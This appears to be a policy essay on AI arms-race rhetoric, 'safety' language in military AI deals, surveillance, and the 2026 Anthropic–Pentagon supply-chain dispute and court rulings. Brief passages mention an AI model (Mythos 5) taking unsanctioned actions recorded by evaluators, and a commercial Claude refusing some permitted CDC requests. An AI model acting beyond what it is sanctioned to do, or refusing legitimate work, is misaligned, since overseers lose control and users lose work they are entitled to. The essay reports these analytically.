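The best example of a warning that favoured a race is "Situational Awareness", which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on controlling AI systems smarter than people, and he wrote that nobody had solved this problem. He also argued that AGI could plausibly arrive by 2027, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and that the United States had to stay ahead of China. He expected the government to take charge of the work in something like the Manhattan Project. He wanted a lead over China partly to give America time to make its systems safe. In terms of the game, though, he argued that both the prize and the risk were enormous, and that the United States should race for the prize despite the risk.

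That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended that Congress fund a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI. The essay had already proposed much the same thing, so it may have had some influence. But Congress created the commission to examine the security risks of economic ties with China, and its members could easily have reached the idea on their own. The commission's drafts and correspondence would show whether they took it from the essay. The recommendation also didn't commit anyone to spending money, and in autumn 2026 private companies were still building America's most capable models.

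Governments' first response to the warnings of 2023 had been more cautious. That November, Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes to test advanced models. Both institutes later dropped "safety" from their names. Britain's became the AI Security Institute in February 2025, and America's became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation that June. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and West, 2025) cites the British announcement, whose title included the words "Tackling AI Security Risks to Unleash Growth". Days before that announcement, Vice-President JD Vance had told a summit in Paris that the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

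Governments talked less about catastrophe as they sped up, whereas we might expect them to have talked about it more if fear of it had been driving them to race. The new names are only modest evidence of a change in policy, though, because the British institute kept testing models for dangerous abilities and found Mythos 5's unsanctioned behaviour in 2026.

The release of R1 by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025 explains the change of mood at least as well. The model rivalled OpenAI's best public reasoning model, and people could download it freely. Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and Trump called the release a "wake-up call" for American industry. R1 may have shown officials, as the British report did in 1941, that a competitor could achieve something they had thought distant or difficult.

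Companies also had reasons to encourage the idea of a race. In 2024, experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues noted that lobbyists were already using China as an argument against regulation. In March 2025, OpenAI used competition with China to argue that Washington should override state AI laws and let developers train on copyrighted material. A company can make this argument without mentioning extinction, and the argument works better if officials aren't thinking about extinction.

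### The American response in autumn 2026

September 2026 is a better test, because warnings were more frequent and came from more senior people than ever before. If warnings push governments to race, we would expect the US government to have tried to develop AI faster.

On 29 September, Trump signed an order telling federal agencies to call the technology "Super Intelligence" where the law allowed. According to Eastern Eye's *Trump’s AI power move*, the order's rationale was that the most advanced systems had gone beyond what people used to mean by artificial intelligence. Trump has said the technology could be bigger than the Industrial Revolution. Five days after signing the order, he put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a Super Intelligence Force to keep America in the lead. Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026) reported that Trump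 had modelled the force on his Space Force, and that he resisted tighter regulation because a slowdown could give Chinese companies an advantage.

Clayton stated most clearly how a warning can become a reason to race. "The risk of not being first is high," he told the *Wall Street Journal*. He argued that coming second would increase both known and unforeseen dangers, and that coming first would help America deal with them. An official who thinks this way will want to go faster each time someone convinces him that AI is more dangerous.

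But there are reasons to doubt that the warnings produced this policy. Clayton also told the newspaper that Trump had insisted on American primacy, so Clayton may have been defending instructions he had already received. Trump had long said that America must stay ahead of China, and he called the warnings a hoax. Khaleej Times names Sacks and Huang as continuing advisers on AI, and both largely dismiss talk of extinction. All three men believed AI was powerful without needing the warnings to persuade them.

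The United States wanted to lead in AI both before and after that September, and its policy changed mostly through a modest increase in attention to risk. According to Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*, Clayton's group had 120 days to report on AI's dangers and opportunities. It was also to review how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and to suggest how agencies could respond better under their existing powers. Companies signed the voluntary White House accord in the same week. None of this slows AI down, but it is hard to describe it as a race that the warnings started. OpenAI's break-ins may have done more than any essay to increase attention to risk, since they gave officials real incidents to investigate.

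Talks with China also moved slightly towards caution. In late September the two governments agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" by November, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to use the dialogue to compare methods for testing advanced models before release. He also said they had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. One aim was to "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems".

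In the game, this kind of contact raises *q*, each state's estimate of the chance that the other will hold back. A government that knows how its rival tests models can better predict what the rival will release. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, the same exchange could be dangerous, because a leader that learns its rival is close behind takes fewer precautions. The talks are therefore safer if the governments share methods for preventing accidents and say little about how capable their models are.

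Xi Jinping and Trump met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi asked for closer coordination to prevent AI risks and keep the technology under human control, while Trump said that AI was almost entirely positive and that he would not allow "globalist" regulation of it, according to Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA*. Bessent said afterwards that the two had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement would reduce one danger of a race but would not slow the race itself.

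Xi's words don't commit China to anything, and China has more to gain than America from a slowdown if its companies are behind. But American officials often describe China as a determined competitor for superintelligence, and *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that so far only Washington appears to be promoting the idea of a race. If that is right, the United States could be repeating the mistake of 1942. American rhetoric might then provoke the Chinese project that Washington fears. The paper says the resulting race would risk an American defeat, a war that could turn nuclear, or an AI that neither side controls.

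American actions also gave Beijing reason to doubt that Washington would hold back. Days before the Shenzhen meeting, the administration tightened restrictions on China's access to the technology behind advanced AI, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. An economist quoted there blamed the new curbs on divisions within the administration, so officials may have disagreed about whether to race China or reassure it.

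## Does the language of AI safety help bring AI into military surveillance?

Heidy Khlaaf, a safety engineer, and Sarah Myers West, a former policy analyst at the Federal Trade Commission, think AI companies and AI safety organisations have made it too easy to judge AI good enough for armies to rely on when deciding whom to watch or attack. Both work at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry. In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, they argue that the field took terms engineers use for nuclear plants and aircraft, weakened their meaning, and so helped unproven models pass for tested ones. They add that companies excuse their haste by citing an arms race with China and speculative existential risks. Their main concern is the use of AI for intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance, which armed forces call ISTAR.

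### How engineers decide what is safe enough

Engineers consider a system safe if it causes no more harm to people, the environment or other things worth protecting than society will tolerate. Whether a system is safe therefore depends on what people use it for. A program that mistranslates one sentence in a hundred is acceptable for restaurant menus but not for intercepted messages that could lead to an air strike.

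Khlaaf and West take their account of risk tolerance from Chauncey Starr, an engineer who worked on the atomic bomb and later on nuclear power. Risk tolerance is the amount of harm a society will put up with, and a risk threshold is the level above which somebody must act. For nuclear power, Starr proposed an upper limit of about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate risks and others should decide which are acceptable.

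Engineers can then turn the decision into a target for a particular safeguard. Khlaaf and West give the example of safety integrity levels (SILs), a common scale for such targets.

| Level | Chance that the safeguard fails when needed | Factor by which it reduces risk |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 4 | 0.001% to 0.01% | 10,000 to 100,000 |
| SIL 3 | 0.01% to 0.1% | 1,000 to 10,000 |
| SIL 2 | 0.1% to 1% | 100 to 1,000 |
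| SIL 1 | 1% to 10% | 10 to 100 |

The required level follows from

highest acceptable chance of failure = accidents tolerated per year / dangerous situations per year.

Suppose a targeting system proposes bombing a hospital ten times a year, and a government will tolerate one such strike in 500 years (both figures are invented). The safeguard that catches these errors must then fail no more than 0.02 per cent of the time (0.002 / 10), which falls within SIL 3. To be 95 per cent confident that it meets this target, testers would need about 15,000 independent, realistic trials without a single failure.

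### Safety cases and red-teaming

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use in a particular setting. Google DeepMind's safety framework describes a robustness target "set based on a safety case". Khlaaf and West object that this is backwards, because society should set the target and the safety case should show whether the system meets it. They also criticise companies that promise to show that a model won't cause a "large-scale catastrophe" but don't define the phrase or say how small the risk must be.

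Khlaaf and West make a similar complaint about red-teaming. In cybersecurity, a red team stages an attack to see whether an organisation notices and responds. In AI, the term usually means provoking a model into harmful answers so that its developer can train it not to give them. This finds faults, but it doesn't show how often the model will misread an intercepted phone call. Khlaaf and West think a general test of an AI model makes no more sense than a general test of vehicles. Aviation regulators, by comparison, certify a particular aircraft design against particular requirements.

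Their main American example is Task Force Lima, which the Defense Department created to work out how to evaluate foundation models. They say it measured broad capabilities instead of building on established military safety practice, and that its replacement, a unit for "rapid user-centric experimentation", has disclosed little about its testing. They also cite reports that the Israeli military used foundation models to transcribe and translate intercepted communications in Gaza, although such models are often inaccurate in Arabic. Errors can accumulate when one system's output feeds another. If translation, identification and location are each right 90 per cent of the time, and their errors are independent, all three will be right only 73 per cent of the time.

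Khlaaf and West document that the terms have changed meaning, that companies' frameworks lack numerical thresholds, and that armed forces use models with known faults. They infer that the new vocabulary helped bring about the military use. They write that this vocabulary "can mislead" the officials responsible for risk, but they don't identify an official who approved a system because of a safety case or a red-team report. The Israeli example supports the inference only weakly, because an army at war has an obvious reason to want more intercepts translated, whatever anyone calls the tests. Approval records would be better evidence, especially if they showed officials accepting a developer's evaluation in place of an ordinary military test.

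Defenders of capability evaluations can reply that these tests measure what a model could help a malicious person do, not how often it fails. An engineer can estimate how often a valve will stick, but someone who wants a weapon will keep trying prompts until one works. Developers also have to decide whether to release a general model before they know all its uses. And the tests often produce evidence against a model, as they did when Britain's AI Security Institute recorded Mythos 5's unsanctioned actions.

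This is a good argument for using the tests to decide whether to release a model. It doesn't justify treating a good result as evidence that the model can identify military targets, and that mistake is easier to make when people use "safety" to mean both a good test result and the ability to identify targets.

### Personal data in commercial models

The focus on catastrophe may also have left military surveillance out of the rules. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, West and Whittaker, 2024) argues that policymakers have concentrated on whether AI could help people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and have neglected its existing uses in intelligence, surveillance, target acquisition and reconnaissance. Its example is President Biden's 2023 executive order, which required reports on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Almost no model had been trained with that much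 computation, so the requirement did not cover the models that armed forces were already trying out.

They think the neglected danger comes from training models on ordinary people's personal data, which developers scrape from the web or buy from data brokers. Outsiders can sometimes recover this data by querying a model, even without access to its weights, the numbers set during training. Some attacks check whether a particular record was in the training data, and others extract the record itself. Deleting someone's data after training can increase the risk of exposure, because an attacker may be able to reconstruct the record from the way the model changed. An adversary could then use the recovered data to watch people or put them on a target list.

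The paper gives several signs of commercial interest in such work. Microsoft suggested that images from OpenAI's DALL-E could help Pentagon computers recognise what is on a battlefield, and the contractor Primer advertised software that writes targeting reports from public sources. Somebody connected a pair of Meta's smart glasses to a face-search service and a language model, and used them to find strangers' names and jobs.

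With the glasses, though, the search service found the personal data and the model only interpreted it. An intelligence agency can buy location records or intercept calls, which is more reliable than extracting personal data from a chatbot. Models probably help surveillance more by analysing data that agencies already hold, and removing personal data from training sets would do little to stop that. Military-only models, which Khlaaf and colleagues suggest governments consider, would also do little to stop it, because they could be harder for an enemy to sabotage but just as useful for surveillance.

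It is also unclear whether governments would have regulated ISTAR if they had worried less about biological weapons. They often exempt their own armed forces from rules on technology, and here they had reasons to do so that were unrelated to fears of extinction.

### How developers opened their models to defence work

OpenAI's usage policy banned "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024, when the company removed the military ban but kept the one on weapons, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (2024). OpenAI said it wanted a clearer document, and later added that some "national security use cases" fitted its mission, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Khlaaf told The Intercept that the new policy put legality ahead of safety. Meyer (2024) reported that Microsoft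 and Palantir agreed in August 2024 to offer GPT-4 to American military and intelligence agencies alongside Palantir's targeting and data-analysis tools.

In October, OpenAI (2024) gave fuller reasons. It said it believed "democracies should continue to take the lead in AI development" and listed safety among the values that would guide its national security work. In December it agreed to help the weapons company Anduril defend against drones. The companies would train models on Anduril's data to "detect, assess and respond" to aerial threats, according to *OpenAI, Anduril partner on AI drone-defense plan* (Axios, 2024). Anduril (2024) called a "shared commitment to AI safety and ethics" a cornerstone of the partnership, and SpaceDaily reported that the companies expected the partnership to help America keep its edge over China.

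Other developers made similar moves. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and contractors. Meta appealed to democratic values and responsible use, and warned that China was investing heavily in rival open models. Days later Anthropic and Palantir announced that defence and intelligence agencies could use Claude to analyse large amounts of data. Anthropic described this as bringing "responsible AI" to classified work. It had already made exceptions to its usage policy to allow some foreign intelligence analysis, but it still barred domestic surveillance, which was the subject of its later dispute with the Pentagon.

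In 2018, Google promised not to build weapons, or surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the promise in February 2025 in a post about responsible AI, writing that "democracies should lead in AI development". OpenAI had used almost the same phrase four months earlier.

OpenAI's *Our approach to government and national security partnerships* (2026) sets out a longer list of principles. They rule out mass domestic surveillance and uses of force without appropriate human judgement, but not intelligence operations, targeting or offensive military operations. The ban on mass surveillance covers a government's own population and others within its jurisdiction, so it doesn't protect people abroad. OpenAI argues that democracies shouldn't go without powerful AI while their adversaries use it.

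The table shows which reasons appear in these seven announcements. "Safety" includes claims that the company or its customer will use AI responsibly.

| Announcement | Safety | Democracy | International competition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, January 2024 | No | No | No |
| OpenAI, October 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Meta, November 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, naming China |
| Anthropic and Palantir, November 2024 | Yes | No | No |
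| OpenAI and Anduril, December 2024 | Yes | Yes | Yes, naming China |
| Google, February 2025 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, July 2026 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safety appears in six of the seven announcements, and democracy and international competition appear in five each. The count shows that companies routinely use the language of safety to present military work as acceptable. It can't show which reason, if any, persuaded anybody, because most of the announcements give all three. The sample is also small, and OpenAI accounts for more than half of it.

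That language is very different from a warning about extinction. OpenAI did not cite the danger of human extinction as a reason for working with the armed forces in any of its four statements. It used safety to reassure people, which a company could do without having warned that AI might kill everyone. OpenAI also did not appeal to safety, democracy or China when it removed its ban, the change that made the rest possible.

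Concern about safety can also create new government uses for AI. In a later post, OpenAI argues that officials with "paper-era methods" can't supervise systems that work at machine speed, and in its principles it suggests AI tools to help them. Such tools might restrain an agency that is spying on people, but they also give the company something else to supply.

### Surveillance proposed for the sake of safety

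Some people who fear catastrophe have argued directly for more surveillance. In his 2019 paper "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", Nick Bostrom asked what would have happened if nuclear bombs had turned out to be easy to make from household materials. If one person in a million wanted to destroy a city, the world would contain about 8,000 such people, and civilisation could survive only by stopping nearly every one. Bostrom thought future technology might create this situation, and governments might then need to monitor everybody. He imagined people wearing tags with cameras and microphones while AI checked the recordings for signs of danger.

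He offered this as something such a world might need, not as a policy for today, and acknowledged that a tyrant could take over the system. That is also the main civil-liberties objection. A government that can watch everyone can crush any opposition, so surveillance might lead to a permanent dictatorship, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe. Universal monitoring also gives no protection if the people running it want to use the weapon. His argument shows that fear of catastrophe can justify surveillance in principle, but not that any agency has bought surveillance for this reason.

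Governments have come closer to adopting monitoring of computing power. Training the largest models takes huge numbers of specialised chips, so officials can find out who is training them by requiring developers or data centres to report. If each chip can do 10¹⁵ operations a second and runs at 40 per cent of that speed, a developer would need about 29,000 chips for 100 days to reach the threshold of 10²⁶ operations in Biden's order. Very few organisations can do that, so a rule at this level intrudes on hardly anyone's private life.

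The objection is that monitoring may not stay at this level. Khlaaf and colleagues point out that developers have matched the performance of large models with much less computing power, so officials can learn little about what a model can do from a fixed threshold. If the computing power needed for a given ability halved every year, a model with the same ability would need only about 28 chips after ten years. Officials would then have to let such a model go unnoticed or start monitoring small companies and university laboratories.

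Screening users affects far more people. OpenAI gives its strongest cybersecurity tools to approved users, and has signed access agreements with several governments and EU institutions. Ordinary chatbot users may be screened in a different way. OpenAI said in 2025 that software flags conversations in which someone seems to be planning violence, and that staff review them and may tell the police if they see an imminent threat.

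Even very accurate screening flags mostly innocent people when the danger is rare. Suppose a chatbot has a billion users, 1,000 of whom are planning an attack. If the software flags 99 per cent of the planners and only 0.1 per cent of everyone else, it will flag 990 planners and about a million innocent people. Only about one flagged user in a thousand is dangerous, and someone has to read the flagged conversations to find out which one. People who know this may stop asking about legitimate subjects such as poisons or extremism, and a government could later demand the records for another purpose.

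These measures are much closer to the purposes of AI safety than a contract with Palantir is, because their supporters want surveillance to prevent a catastrophe. But companies and police also screen for fraud and child abuse, so fear of AI isn't the only reason to build such systems.

### Surveillance AI before the safety debate

Much of the technology for AI surveillance came from computer vision, the use of computers to interpret images and video. *The Surveillance AI Pipeline* (Kalluri, Agnew and colleagues, 2023) studied more than 19,000 papers from the field's leading conference between 1990 and 2020, and more than 23,000 patents that cited them. *Nature* published a later version in 2025.

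The researchers read 100 of the papers and 100 of the patents closely. According to Scimex's *Big Brother IS watching you!*, a press release about the *Nature* version, 90 per cent of these papers and 86 per cent of these patents involved extracting data about people. The researchers also searched all the patents for words that indicated surveillance, such as terms for bodies, faces or places where people live. They checked ten patents for each word and dropped unreliable words such as "store", which often referred to computer memory.

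Surveillance patents cited 50 per cent of the 664 papers from the 1990s that were later cited by patents, and 79 per cent of the 2,327 such papers from the 2010s. The number of papers cited by surveillance patents rose more than fivefold, from about 332 to about 1,838, while the number cited only by other patents rose from about 332 to 489. The pattern was widespread across institutions. At 74 per cent of institutions with at least ten papers cited by patents, surveillance patents cited most of those papers.

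The definition of surveillance is broad enough that it could cover a patent for a car that brakes for pedestrians. Patents may also have become longer, which would make any given word more likely to appear. But Kalluri and colleagues found that some documents referred to people only as "objects", so the search could have missed real surveillance. A patent also doesn't show that anybody built the invention or that an army bought it.

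Even so, the timing counts against the claim that surveillance AI needed the language of AI safety. The comparison leaves out papers published after 2017, so all of the research in it predates ChatGPT, the extinction statement and the companies' safety frameworks. The study didn't test whether concern about safety played any part, and it can't show whether that concern helps to sell language models now. The safety movement also paid for a little of the study, through Kalluri's fellowship from Open Philanthropy.

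Military buying supports the same conclusion. In 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which used computer vision to search drone footage, years before it could buy a large language model from a company known for its caution. In July 2025 it offered contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Days earlier, xAI's chatbot Grok had generated public posts praising Hitler, so the Pentagon evidently did not require a reputation for careful products.

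Reassurance may matter more to the people who build the models. Google gave up its work on Maven after thousands of its employees protested in 2018, and other contractors continued the project. When OpenAI drafted its principles for national security work in 2026, it held listening sessions with staff and involved its safety researchers. If those discussions persuaded engineers to accept work they would otherwise have refused, the language of safety did help bring AI into the armed forces, even if it never persuaded military leaders. Comparing resignations, internal surveys and refusals to join military projects across companies with different reputations for safety could test this.

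## What happened when an AI company refused to allow mass surveillance?

In February 2026 Anthropic refused to let the US Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department) use its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. The department declared the company a risk to its supply chain. Anthropic sued in two courts, winning in one and losing in the other. The dispute bears on the claims that a reputation for caution helps AI developers sell to the armed forces and that caution is profitable.

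### The contract and the two limits

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the Pentagon gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. By then national security staff had Claude Gov, a version made for them with a looser usage policy than the commercial one. They could use it for foreign intelligence analysis, some intelligence collection and offensive cyber operations, but not for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack people without a human decision.

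These limits still allowed most military surveillance, because the ban protected only Americans. The limits were also only contractual. Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do, so it relied on the Pentagon to follow them.

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform. The Pentagon said Anthropic must first drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two limits. In a memorandum on 9 January 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, extended the demand to the whole industry by telling the department to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. He promised to replace "utopian idealism" about responsible AI with "hard-nosed realism".

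Dario Amodei explained his objections in emails to Emil Michael, the under secretary who was negotiating for the Pentagon. He thought Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, where a mistake could kill people. He also argued that AI made new kinds of surveillance possible "in ways that existing law was not written to address". A promise to obey the law doesn't prevent surveillance that is legal only because nobody could do it before. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if it could not accept the limits.

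### The ultimatum and the ban

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. By an Anthropic executive's undisputed account, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable, but said that many other suppliers had never raised them. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without limits. These threats are hard to reconcile, since the first treats Claude as a danger to national security and the second treats it as essential.

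Amodei announced on 26 February that Anthropic could not "in good conscience" agree. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic.

Hegseth made the formal determination on 3 March under two statutes, which is why there were two lawsuits. Michael had written the four-page risk assessment behind it while he was still negotiating with Anthropic, although Pentagon regulations assign such assessments to the under secretary for intelligence. On 4 March, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

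### OpenAI's deal

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. The California court did not describe the agreement's terms, but Hegseth's January memorandum required the "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract, so OpenAI probably accepted some version of it. The agreement reportedly also included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed as "safety theater" in a message to his staff that later leaked. OpenAI was a rival that had just taken over his customer, so his opinion is weak evidence of how well the safety layer works.

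OpenAI's July principles also rule out mass domestic surveillance, so the two companies' stated limits are much the same. Whether they differ in practice depends on whether OpenAI can withhold its models from a surveillance programme that the government considers lawful. If it can't, its principle prohibits nothing that the law doesn't already prohibit. But if OpenAI does have that power, the Pentagon gave it something similar to what it punished Anthropic for demanding.

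Some employees of OpenAI and Google supported Anthropic in court. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists a brief they filed in a personal capacity. Talk of responsible AI had evidently not persuaded everyone at those companies that the Pentagon's position was acceptable.

### The government's argument

The government's main argument is that elected officials should decide how the armed forces use a weapon or a tool. Voters elect the president and Congress and can remove them, but nobody elected Amodei. On this view, a supplier that forbids a lawful use of AI is replacing the judgement of elected officials with its own. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief for the government, accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business. But in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*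 (Thayer, 2026), he objects to a supplier of critical AI keeping control over lawful military uses, because commanders then can't be certain how they may use it.

The second argument is that a model that refuses an instruction during an operation could get soldiers killed. Michael testified that on 4 December 2025 Anthropic's leaders told officials that the officials would have to call the company in real time to get an exception to one of its limits. That would work poorly during a missile attack that lasts a few minutes.

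The government had less evidence that Anthropic would obstruct an operation. A commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the federal Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic had worked with the agency to fix the problem. An unnamed Anthropic executive had also questioned Claude's use in a military operation, but nobody tried to stop it. Amodei told the Pentagon before the ban that the company had no objection.

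These arguments are good reasons for the Pentagon to buy another model, and Anthropic accepted that it could. They also give the Pentagon some reason to keep Claude out of its contractors' work, since a contractor might build Claude into a system that commanders rely on. But they don't justify forbidding a company that makes boots for the army from using Claude in its accounts department. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth had no legal authority for a ban that broad.

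Amodei's point about outdated law also weakens the argument for deferring to elected officials, because Congress can't have chosen a form of surveillance it never considered. But that doesn't mean a company should choose instead, and Congress could settle the matter by passing a law.

### Two statutes, two rulings

Judge Rita Lin of the California court suspended the government's actions on 26 March and ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. The D.C. Circuit Court of Appeals had refused in April to suspend the separate exclusion while it considered the case. The judges weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against interfering with military purchases during a war (Washington Examiner, *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation*). On 25 September they ruled for the government by two votes to one. Judge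 Gregory Katsas wrote the opinion, Judge Neomi Rao joined it and Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

| | California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
| Who might create the risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
| Final item in the statute's list of dangers | "otherwise subvert" | "otherwise manipulate" |
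| Does the supplier need a hostile motive? | Yes | No |
| Did the Pentagon's procedural failures matter? | Yes, proper steps might have changed the decision | No, the errors were harmless |
| Why did the Pentagon act? | To punish public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |

Part of the disagreement comes from the wording of the statutes. Congress passed section 3252 because it worried that hostile suppliers might hide malicious code in military systems. Lin held that it covers covert sabotage, not a company that states its terms openly. The Pentagon first argued that Anthropic might switch Claude off during an operation. After Anthropic showed that it could not reach an installed model, the Pentagon dropped that argument and claimed instead that the company might tamper with a future version. Lin replied that the Pentagon tests each version and decides whether to install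 it, and that any AI supplier could pose the same danger.

Section 4713 is part of the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label* reports that Katsas took "manipulate" to mean "arrange, operate, or control". On this reading, the supplier's reasons do not matter, and a company manipulates a model when it trains it to refuse certain tasks, even openly and with good intentions. Katsas did not need to find that Lin had misread the statute she applied, because section 4713 is broader.

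Anthropic objected that "manipulate" should also mean something malicious, because the same sentence lists sabotage and maliciously adding unwanted functions. Henderson, dissenting, reached the same conclusion about intent, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). She would have held that the Pentagon used the law unlawfully.

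The majority's reading could apply well beyond AI. In *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a logistics company would become a supply chain risk by refusing to send staff into a war zone without enough protection. The government could answer that the secretary must still find an exclusion necessary, but the D.C. Circuit's deference to Hegseth suggests judges won't examine such findings closely.

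The judges also disagreed about why the Pentagon acted. Lin saw the ban as retaliation for speech that the First Amendment protects. Hegseth had accused Anthropic of "a master class in arrogance", and Michael said in his assessment that the risk had grown partly because the company was behaving in an "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The ban came the day after Amodei's public statement, although similar limits had been in force for two years and the Pentagon had never recorded a concern about Anthropic as a supplier.

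Katsas found that Anthropic's advocacy had not caused its exclusion. In his view, the Pentagon acted because the company refused a clause that the Pentagon considered essential. The timing is consistent with this, since Amodei had campaigned for AI safety for years without losing his government work, and the ban came only when he rejected the clause.

Both judges could be partly right, because they reviewed different measures. Lin also considered Trump's order to every agency and Hegseth's ban on all commerce between Anthropic and military contractors. Anthropic's refusal of the clause can explain why the Pentagon stopped wanting Claude, but anger at the publicity is a more likely reason the housing finance agency had to stop using it. A supplier that refused the same clause privately would make a useful comparison.

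### After the appeal court's ruling

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case on 13 October. The former CIA director Leon Panetta was among those supporting the request, Law360 reported in *Catholic Scholars, Ex-Nat'l Security Officials Back Anthropic* (Foretek, 2026). The government replied on 18 November that the case raised no legal question broad enough to need the full court, according to *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026).

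The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the D.C. Circuit would probably grant it because the court had reversed rulings favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer note that such requests usually fail, but think the dissent and the conflict with Lin's ruling give this one a better chance.

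In the meantime, both rulings are in effect. Lin's injunction still blocks the designation under section 3252 and the bans at other agencies, but the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its own contracts under section 4713. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, contractors need not remove Anthropic's products until a Pentagon contracting officer tells them to in writing. Even then, they can generally keep using Claude for work unrelated to the contract. Steptoe reported that, as of 19 October, the Pentagon had not posted the formal order it needs to apply the exclusion broadly.

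### Did refusing pay?

The refusal cost Anthropic some business almost at once. Before Lin's injunction of 26 March, more than a hundred business customers told the company they were worried about the ban. One partner, which had been paying Anthropic several million dollars a year, switched to a competing model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Anthropic estimated that the full ban would remove 50 to 100 per cent of its revenue from defence contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and reduce its total revenue for 2026 by several billion dollars.

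Most of that larger loss had not happened, because the injunction came within a month. It is also unclear how much the company lost from the Pentagon itself. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse reports that the Pentagon cancelled its contracts with Anthropic, but government lawyers later told Lin that Anthropic's federal contracts had not yet ended.

Losing the whole $200 million agreement would have cost Anthropic little relative to its revenue. Spread evenly over two years, the agreement was worth $50 million every six months, about 0.3 per cent of the $16.3 billion that Anthropic earned in the first half of 2026. A hypothetical legal bill of $50 million would be the same share. The threatened loss of billions was more serious. A loss of $3 billion, also a hypothetical figure, would have equalled about 9 per cent of a year's revenue at the pace of those six months.

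The possible gains are harder to identify. The publicity may have helped Anthropic recruit staff and attract customers who liked its stand. Government lawyers argued that the ban had not hurt the company, citing its higher valuation and news reports from April and June of its growing revenue. Lin gave this argument little weight because the injunction had already lifted the ban. The growth also doesn't prove that Anthropic gained from refusing, since a company can grow quickly despite losing customers.

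Anthropic's revenue was growing so quickly that a gain or loss of 9 per cent would not show in the total. Anthropic also announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, less than six weeks after the ban, and the model's abilities gave customers a separate reason to choose the company. On 17 April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos, and news reports around that time said the National Security Agency and NASA had begun using it.

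Anthropic could separate some of these causes by using its sales records to compare customers that hold defence contracts with similar customers that don't. Mythos would have appealed to both groups, but the ban threatened mainly the defence contractors. If their spending grew more slowly than the other group's after 27 February, the difference would be a reasonable estimate of the revenue Anthropic lost to the ban. It would not measure any gain in reputation, because admiration for the refusal could have raised spending in both groups. To measure that gain, researchers would have to ask new customers why they chose Anthropic, and some might give a flattering answer.

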